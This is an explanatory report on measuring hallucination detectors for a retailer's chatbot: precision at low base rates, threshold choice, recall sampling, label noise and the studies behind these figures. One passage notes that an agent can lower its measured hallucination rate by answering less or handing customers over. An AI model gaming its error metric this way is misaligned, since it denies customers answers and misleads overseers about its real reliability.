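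With GPT-4o-mini, HalluDetect had a precision of 54% and a recall of 94%. The rating step can't fix all of its errors. For example, HalluDetect flagged an email address as unsupported although the customer had provided it earlier, and it missed a false but plausible address for an airline office. Checking a conversation took about 2.5 times as many tokens as the chatbot had used to conduct it.

The comparison may favour HalluDetect, because the annotators used its flags when they labelled the conversations and could easily have overlooked errors it had not flagged. The conversations are also harder than ordinary customer service conversations, since legal experts designed them to test difficult points.

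### A strong judge with the source text

The next test has a hallucination rate much closer to the retailer's 3%. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied peer reviews, which researchers write to assess papers submitted to a conference. Two experts, who had not seen any detector's output, compared 1,161 real reviews with the papers and found that 20 of them (1.7%) made a false or unsupported claim about the paper. In other real reviews, the team found errors such as naming the wrong version of a language model and giving a threshold as 0.5 when the paper used 0.2.

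The team then tested several judges on the same reviews:

| Judge | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on artificial errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |

The standard prompt supplies text from the paper and tells the judge to ignore opinions. Lin and colleagues do not describe a separate set-up for Claude, so it presumably received the same material. These judges could compare each claim with its source, as the retailer's judge could if it received the returns page. The result doesn't show how well Claude would judge claims without the source text.

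Access to the source did not by itself keep false flags low. Qwen3-32B, which was also the best judge in AuthenHallu, wrongly flagged 17% of the sound answers there without any source text, and 30% of the sound reviews when it had text from the paper. Length may explain part of the increase, because a review has about 27 sentences and one mistaken objection flags all of it. But Claude wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the same reviews.

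Claude's recall of 85% is very uncertain because the test had only 20 errors. Claude caught 17 of them, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97%. GPT-OSS-120B caught all 20, but its interval starts at 83%, so the test can't establish that it catches more errors than Claude. The false-positive rate is much more certain because there were 1,141 sound reviews. Claude's interval is 0.05% to 0.8%, far below GPT-OSS-120B's rate of 33%.

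If its rates held for the retailer, Claude would catch 255 of the 300 daily hallucinations and raise about 26 false alarms. At the unfavourable ends of both intervals, it would catch 186 and raise about 75 false alarms, so 71% of its flags would be correct. That would be far better than the results of the other judges in the table.

Human reviewers made these errors, so it's unclear whether the rates would hold for a language model's errors. A person who misremembers a number in a paper may make a different kind of mistake from a model that was given the returns page. The experts may also have missed some errors. If so, a few of the apparent false alarms were correct, and the detector missed more errors than the table shows.

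### Why benchmark scores do not carry over

Two common explanations for the gap between benchmarks and real use are that real errors are rarer and that benchmark errors are artificial. HalluPeer makes it possible to separate them. Its trained version of Qwen3-32B was trained on human reviews in which a language model had changed individual sentences to make them false. On a test set where about half the reviews contained such a change, its recall was 85% and its precision 87%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the sound reviews. On the real reviews, its precision was only 7%.

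The rarity of real errors accounts for nearly all of this drop in precision. If recall and the false-positive rate had stayed the same, the detector would have caught 17 of the 20 real errors and raised about 145 false alarms, for a precision of about 10%. The rest comes from the false-positive rate, which was 22% on the real reviews instead of 13%. By the same calculation, the precision of the best judge in AuthenHallu would fall from 63% to about 10% if only 3% of the answers were hallucinated.

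Training on artificial errors worked in this case, since the detector caught every real error. Its F1 also changed by no more than two points when a different language model had inserted the errors. This may be because each change affected only one sentence of a human-written text, which leaves fewer clues in the style than HaluEval's machine-written answers do. The retailer should therefore find out how a benchmark's errors were made before relying on a score.

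Simple questions also make benchmarks easier. A trivia question asks for one fact, and a program can compare the answer with a stored one. A customer may describe a broken kettle, mention two dates and ask what to do. The answer combines a rule, a calculation and some advice, and it may get just one of these wrong. The low scores for summaries in OpenHalDet suggest that detectors work less well when a text contains many claims, although summaries also differ from answers in other ways.

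If a detector gives "Can I help with anything else?" a higher score than a statement of the wrong return limit, any threshold that catches the error will also flag the polite question. The retailer would have to remove such conversational sentences before scoring, or use a judge that classifies them as making no factual claim.

Uncertain labels can raise or lower a detector's score. Random labelling mistakes make a good detector look worse, because some of its correct flags count as false alarms. Systematic mistakes can make a poor detector look better, as when ROUGE-L labels long answers as hallucinated and the detector also tends to flag long answers. Adding test questions reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a biased labelling rule.

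A newer assistant may make errors that are harder to detect, especially if it repeats them, which may be one reason semantic entropy did so poorly on GPT-5.4's answers. But newer judges are much better at comparing an answer with a source. Most of the judges and detectors in this section rely on small or older models, so their results probably underestimate what a current judge can do. Even Claude Opus 4.7 is older than the models the retailer could use now.

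None of these five studies tests a current judge on a current assistant's answers to real customers. AuthenHallu has real users, but its models are old and it has no source documents. The legal chatbot study has documents and long conversations, but experts played the customers. The peer-review study has a strong judge and a realistic error rate, but people rather than models wrote the reviews.

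## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring errors on live traffic

Because no published test matches its situation, the retailer has to choose a threshold and measure its detector on its own answers. Suppose the detector gives every answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, and the retailer is considering two thresholds. At 0.5, recall is 70% and the false-positive rate is 10%. At 0.8, recall is 30% and the false-positive rate is 1%. On a day with 300 hallucinated answers among 10,000, the two thresholds give these results:

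| Threshold | Flags | Hallucinated answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Hallucinated answers missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,180 | 210 | 970 | 90 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 187 | 90 | 97 | 210 | 48% |

With recall R, false-positive rate F and base rate π, the general formula is

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π)).

### Review capacity and the cost of a miss

If a reviewer can read 200 answers a day, the higher threshold needs one reviewer and the lower one needs six. A retailer with a single reviewer gains nothing from the lower threshold. If that person reads a random 200 of the 1,180 flagged answers, they will find about 36 hallucinated ones, compared with 90 at the higher threshold. Reading the 200 highest-scoring answers first would work better, but is almost the same as setting the threshold at 0.8.

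If the retailer can hire more reviewers, the choice of threshold depends on the cost of missing a hallucination. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 flags 993 more answers, 120 of which are hallucinated, so catching each additional hallucination takes about 8.3 reviews. If a review costs $1, the lower threshold saves money when a missed hallucination costs more than $8.30 on average. A wrong answer about gift wrapping probably costs less than that, but one about whether an iron works on 110 volts could cost far more, so the retailer may want a lower threshold for questions about electrical safety.

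Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, while a better detector can reduce both. At the rates from Lin and colleagues' peer-review test, the trained Qwen detector would flag about 2,440 of the retailer's answers a day to catch all 300 hallucinations. The Claude judge would catch 85% of the hallucinations with fewer than 300 flags. It makes sense to compare several detectors before spending much time tuning one detector's threshold.

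### Why most flags are false when errors are rare

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied this problem in programs that check scientific references. Their benchmark contains 2,526 references, about 59% of them false. They assumed that only about 2% of references in real submissions are false and recalculated each program's precision for that rate. The table shows five of the programs. The DOI lookup only checks whether a paper's identifier exists.

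| Verifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5.0% | 16.3% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15.4% | 10.7% | 23.6% |
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4.3% | 9.4% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41.1% | 4.0% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of the independent programs, would raise about five false alarms for every false reference it caught. Kim and colleagues' own program reached 25% precision, but they left it out of the ranking because they had developed it alongside the benchmark's error categories. The language models in the table had to judge the references from memory, so a judge that can read the returns page should do better.

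At any base rate, the program with the highest ratio of recall to false-positive rate has the highest precision. This ratio is 7 at the retailer's lower threshold and 30 at the higher one. Precision also rises with the base rate. For Claude Opus 4.7, it is 2.9% when 0.5% of references are false and 71.6% when 30% are.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that a detector classifies correctly, is misleading when errors are rare. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that the output filters of a customer-service agent identified hallucinated content with over 95% accuracy. A detector that never flagged anything would be 97% accurate on the retailer's traffic.

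A real retailer wouldn't know its base rate, and figures from elsewhere are a poor substitute. When OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of chats, to predict rates of undesirable behavior in its own production data, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is useful for behavior whose frequency varies ten-thousandfold, but a prediction of 3% would be compatible with a real rate anywhere from 0.3% to 33%.

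One deployed service, a Korean financial chatbot that answers from retrieved documents, was near the upper end of that range. In a field test described in *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), assessors read 2,265 of its answers and marked 960 as faulty in some way. Experts then inspected 434 of the 960 and found that 224, or 51.6%, were hallucinations. Applying this share to all 960 gives a hallucination rate of 21.9% across the 2,265 answers.

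This estimate assumes that the 434 were typical and that the assessors overlooked no hallucinations in the other 1,305 answers. About a seventh of the confirmed cases were irrelevant answers or wrongful refusals, which don't count under the retailer's definition. Without them, the rate is about 19%. At that base rate, the retailer's lower threshold would have a precision of 62% instead of 18%.

### A second check on flagged answers

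The retailer can send flagged answers to a stronger model before a person reads them. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim et al., 2026) describes such a system, built at Microsoft to detect risky chatbot behavior, such as claiming to have emotions. A lightweight classifier scores every response, with the threshold set as high as possible while keeping recall at 90% or more on human-labelled responses. An LLM judge then checks only the flagged responses, and a flag stands if the judge confirms it.

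On separate test data, the two stages together had 86% precision and 76% recall, compared with 80% and 78% for the judge alone. They used 73% fewer judge calls on the test data and 97% fewer on WildChat.

Suppose the retailer's second judge confirms 90% of the correct flags and rejects 90% of the false ones. Of the 1,180 flags at the lower threshold, 189 correct and 97 false ones remain. Precision rises from 18% to 66%, while recall falls from 70% to 63%. At 0.8 cents per verdict, the second check costs about $9 a day. The calculation is too optimistic if both models make the same mistakes, for example if both wrongly flag polite closing sentences.

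The judge in the second stage needs testing too. *MAM-AI* (2026) used two stages to check 2,989 answers from an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The first stage, a detector called Lynx, had precision of only 36% to 57%, partly because it flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then sorted the flagged answers into categories, and only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. Another judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had failed validation because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations.

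### Finding the errors that nobody flagged

By reviewing flagged answers, the retailer can estimate the detector's precision but not its recall, because the missed errors are among the answers nobody reads. Akpinar and colleagues checked only flagged responses in several collections of real conversations, and note that this prevents them from estimating recall or the base rate there.

A detector can look perfect if auditors check only the answers it flagged. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of four versions of a verifier. The auditors checked only questions that at least one version had flagged, and found 59 hallucinations. The four versions together were therefore bound to have caught all 59, a limitation the paper mentions. A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the 59, so there may well have been others that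 no run caught.

To estimate recall, the retailer has to label a random sample of unflagged answers as well. Suppose it uses the lower threshold and labels 200 of the 1,180 flagged answers and 600 of the 8,820 unflagged ones. Reviewers find 36 hallucinated answers in the first sample and 6 in the second. That is 18% and 1%, so the estimated totals are

flagged: 0.18 × 1,180 = 212
unflagged: 0.01 × 8,820 = 88
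recall: 212 / (212 + 88) = 71%.

This estimate is close to the true 70%, but it depends heavily on the six errors in the second sample. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged answers that are hallucinated runs from about 0.4% to 2.2%, or between 32 and 191 missed hallucinations. Recall could therefore be from 53% to 87%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the flagged answers. If one reviewer spent 12 days labelling 2,400 unflagged answers and found 24 errors, the range would narrow to between 62% and 79%.

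The retailer can use its labels more efficiently by dividing answers into groups by score and sampling some groups more heavily. In a simulation by the Reserve Bank of Australia, reported in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), drawing 60 cases from each of ten groups instead of sampling at random reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli (2026) describes a related method, developed at Amazon, for classifiers that rarely make errors. This method also varies the chance of selection within each group, and it can improve the estimates even when the scores only roughly indicate where the errors are.

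Each label then needs a weight equal to the number of answers it represents. Suppose 820 of the unflagged answers score just below the threshold and the other 8,000 score much lower, and reviewers label 300 from each group. Each error found in the first group represents about 2.7 answers, and each error in the second about 27, so one extra error among the low scores can change the estimate considerably. Labelling fewer of the low-scoring answers would be risky if the detector measures disagreement between repeated answers, because errors that the model repeats consistently get low scores.

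### An operator whose alarm stayed silent

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe what happens when nobody checks the unflagged cases. They work at Lumi, which runs ordering assistants for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. They tested a Singapore coffee brand's assistant in simulated conversations with five to nine customer turns.

In one batch, the automatic alarm caught two of the nine recurring problems that people identified. In another batch, of 100 conversations, it flagged no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Some of the defects were hallucinations, such as an invented statistic or an item in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered. In others, the assistant failed to place an order the customer had confirmed.

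The LLM judge had flagged many of these problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart. But its scoring form had only three headings: intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge recorded 113 of the 114 problems under brand voice. The alarm went off only if the assistant gave no response or failed a fixed rule, so the judge's scores had no effect on it.

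The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the simulation deliberately included many difficult conversations. But any operator can make the same mistake of leaving a judge unconnected to the alarm. The retailer can test for it by putting 20 answers with known errors through the whole system and counting how many alarms reach a reviewer.

Human annotators also missed defects. Two annotators independently read 80 of Lumi's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and 8 of these conversations were the same. They disagreed on eight conversations, seven of which contained a real defect that one annotator had missed.

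### Labelling without a trusted source

The retailer's reviewers face a similar problem, since no database contains the right answer to every question. They can check answers about returns against the current policy, but for a product question they may have to read the manual or ask the manufacturer. They will still be unable to tell whether some answers are correct, and they need a separate "unclear" label for these because guessing would hide the uncertainty. If the 600 unflagged answers include 6 confirmed hallucinations and 6 unclear ones, the estimated recall is 71% if all the unclear answers are sound and 55% if they are all hallucinated.

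Reviewers' mistakes matter most among the unflagged answers, where real errors are rarest. If a reviewer wrongly marks 1% of sound answers as hallucinated, a sample of 600 will contain about six such mistakes. The recall estimate is based on only six errors, so all of them could be reviewer mistakes, and the detector might have missed almost nothing. A second person should therefore check every answer in this sample that was marked as hallucinated.

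*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for human mistakes if their rates are known. The share that a reviewer marks as hallucinated is

observed share = s·π + a·(1 − π),

where s is the share of real hallucinations that the reviewer recognises and a is the share of sound answers that the reviewer marks by mistake. Solving for π gives the true share. The method can also correct the measured recall and false-positive rate of an LLM judge, but only if the judge and the reviewer make their mistakes independently.

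If nobody knows these rates, the retailer can sometimes estimate them using two imperfect labellers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) builds on Hui and Walter's 1980 method. The retailer would divide its answers into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and have a reviewer and an LLM judge label both. In each group, it would measure the share of answers marked as hallucinated by both labellers, only the reviewer, only the judge, or neither. Because the four shares add up to 1, each group provides three independent numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns: the hallucination rate in each group and the recall and false-positive rate of each labeller.

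The calculation requires the two groups to have different hallucination rates and each labeller to have the same error rates in both. The labellers' mistakes must also be independent. If the reviewer and the judge both rely on an outdated returns page, they will give the same false labels, and the calculation will count their agreement as evidence that the labels are correct.

Even trained people disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Ren and colleagues' annotators disagreed in about 18% of cases. The retailer therefore needs written rules for its reviewers.

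### Estimating the hallucination rate

The retailer's managers will want to know how many answers are hallucinated, and the number of flags doesn't tell them. At the lower threshold, the detector flags 11.8% of the answers although only 3% are hallucinated. If its recall R and false-positive rate F are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 converts the flag rate p into an estimate:

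π = (p − F) / (R − F).

With the retailer's numbers, the estimate is (0.118 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 3.0%. But the same flag rate gives 4.6% if the false-positive rate is really 9%, and 1.4% if it is 11%. Measuring a false-positive rate of 10% to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 labelled sound answers, so this method saves no work unless the retailer can use the measured rates for a long time.

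*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to LLM judges, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points. In the second paper, the judge correctly accepted 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 others. That is a false-positive rate of 3.2%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If the retailer tested its detector on as few answers and got the same rates, its estimated hallucination rate could be anywhere from zero to more than 5%.

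If the detector flags nothing, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, no matter how many defects there are, as Zhang and colleagues point out for Lumi's alarm.

Using a judge's error rates on one model's answers to evaluate another model is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this at the job site Indeed. The difference R − F, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it judged answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 when it judged answers by Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could make the less accurate model look better, with a confidence interval that wrongly ruled out the true ranking.

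*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a judge's error rates generally can't be carried over from one agent to another. A retailer that switches to a new target model therefore needs new labels to tell whether the hallucination rate has fallen.

Prediction-powered inference avoids the need to know the detector's error rates. It starts with the hallucination rate in a labelled random sample and adjusts it if the sample contains unusually many or few flags. Fiedler gives the formula for a version called PPI++:

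estimated rate = h + λ(p_all − p_sample).

Here h is the share of hallucinated answers in the sample, p_all is the flag rate in the whole log, p_sample is the flag rate in the sample, and λ controls the size of the adjustment. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 random answers and find that 3.4% are hallucinated. The detector flagged 13.0% of the sample and 11.8% of all answers. With λ = 0.17, the value that gives the most precise estimate in this example, the estimated hallucination rate is 3.4% + 0.17 × (11.8% − 13.0%) = 3.2%.

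How much this helps depends on the detector. For the retailer's detector at the lower threshold, the adjustment reduces the variance of the estimate by only about 10%, equivalent to roughly 110 extra labels. For a detector with the recall and false-positive rate of the Claude judge in the peer-review test, it would reduce the variance by about three quarters, as much as labelling four times as many answers. The original version of prediction-powered inference fixes λ at 1, which would more than triple the variance with the retailer's detector, so ignoring the detector would be better.

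*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that such methods are valid because of how the labelled sample was drawn and need no assumptions about the model's errors. Answers that reviewers happened to read or customers complained about can't replace a random sample.

The 800 labels from the recall example give a usable estimate of the hallucination rate. Adding the 212 flagged and 88 unflagged hallucinations gives 300, or 3.0%. Given the uncertainty about the unflagged answers, the rate is between 2.4% and 4.0%.

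### What complaints and thumbs-down reveal

Customers sometimes know things that the detector and the reviewers don't. For example, a customer who plugs in the iron finds out whether it works on 110 volts. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether feedback contains information that models miss. They inserted errors into 500 answers to difficult questions and had a model revise the answers with and without simulated feedback about the error.

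When only the revision with feedback fixed the error, an LLM judge preferred it in just 55% of cases if a strong model had written the revisions, and in 81% if a weaker model had. The judge often failed to recognise corrections that the strong model couldn't make without help. The figures for real conversations were lower, at 34% and 54%, but they are less reliable because another judge, which agreed poorly with a human annotator, had decided which revisions fixed the problem.

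Much of the feedback in real conversations concerns personal wishes. For example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, although the first recipe contained no mistake. A model classified only 47.9% of the negative feedback as relevant to everyone who asks the same question. People checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86% of them.

A thumbs-down on the retailer's assistant may similarly mean that the customer dislikes the policy. Suppose customers give a thumbs-down to 10% of hallucinated answers and 2% of sound ones. The retailer would receive 224 thumbs-downs a day, of which 30, or 13%, would be for hallucinated answers.

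Complaints also miss some kinds of error more often than others. A customer who is told that the return window is 60 days instead of 30 will complain when the shop refuses the return on day 45, more than six weeks after the answer. If the answer was 14 days, the customer may keep the kettle and never learn of the mistake.

Complaints therefore can't be used to estimate the hallucination rate, but they are a good source of test cases. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The retailer can also check how many of the confirmed errors from complaints its detector flagged. If the detector flagged only 12 of 40 despite an estimated recall of 71%, it is probably worse at catching the kinds of error that customers notice.

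### When to measure again

The retailer should repeat the measurement when the provider changes the endpoint or when the retailer changes its returns page, product range or detector prompt. In a test on 150 references, Kim and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

The detector's error rate can also change on its own. In a September 2026 repeat of the main test, Claude Opus 4.7 had a false-positive rate of 15.4%, up from 7.2% in May. A threshold set in May would therefore have produced about twice as many false alarms by September. At the same recall and a 2% base rate, this would cut precision roughly in half.

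The daily number of flags gives an early warning. At a flag rate of 11.8%, random variation usually moves the count by no more than about 65 from 1,180, so 1,300 flags would be unusual. But the extra 120 could come from 200 more hallucinated answers or from a rise in the false-positive rate from 10% to 11.2%, and telling which requires new labels.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, proposes D3M, an alarm that needs no new labels. D3M trains a classifier that can produce many slightly different versions of itself. D3M raises an alarm when these versions disagree more on new data than on earlier data. The retailer might adapt it for a trained detector, but it can't monitor an LLM judge because it doesn't yet work for classification by prompting.

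A small daily sample is more practical. If a reviewer labels 20 flagged and 60 unflagged answers a day, the retailer collects the 800 labels needed for a new recall estimate every ten days. Someone who checks the results every day will eventually see an alarming figure by chance. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* therefore recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often someone checks it.

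The retailer needs to choose the threshold on one set of labeled answers and measure its performance on another. Otherwise it will tend to pick a threshold that looks good by chance. It should also check that hallucinated answers get higher scores than correct ones. In *HalluScan*, three of six detectors gave small models' correct answers higher hallucination scores than their false ones.

### What to do with a flag

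If the check finishes before the customer sees the answer, the retailer can withhold a flagged answer. NVIDIA describes a customer-support system that replaces suspicious answers with an apology or passes the conversation to a human agent. At the retailer's lower threshold, an automatic apology would stop 210 hallucinated answers a day but deny 970 customers a correct answer. At the higher threshold, it would stop 90 hallucinated answers a day and deny 97 customers a correct one.

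Withholding answers also makes the hallucination rate look better without improving the assistant, so the retailer should report the share of customers who received no answer next to that rate. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which describes a customer-support agent, notes that an agent can lower its hallucination rate by answering less, asking more questions or handing customers over. Its operator first tests a new version on live traffic. People then review production conversations, and fewer than 5% of the reviewed segments are allowed to contain a critical error. Even if reviewers found no such errors, they would need to read 59 random segments to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

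A warning doesn't delay anyone, but at 18% precision, more than four out of five warnings would appear on correct answers, and customers would soon ignore them. A link to the returns page is more useful because the customer can check the limit there, although it won't help if the page contains the same error.

Sending flagged answers to a person protects customers best if that person can reply quickly. Kim and colleagues recommend treating a flag as a reason for human review, because flagging a reference amounts to accusing a named author. Review also gives the retailer labels, but labels from flagged answers alone can't show what the detector missed.

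The retailer can use both thresholds at once. The 187 answers that score above 0.8 go to a reviewer before the customer sees them. The other 993 answers above 0.5 go out immediately with a link to the relevant page, except those about electrical safety, which a reviewer reads first. About 120 of the 993 are hallucinated. If a reviewer finds one of these later, the retailer can send the customer the correct answer, provided the log records who received the wrong one.
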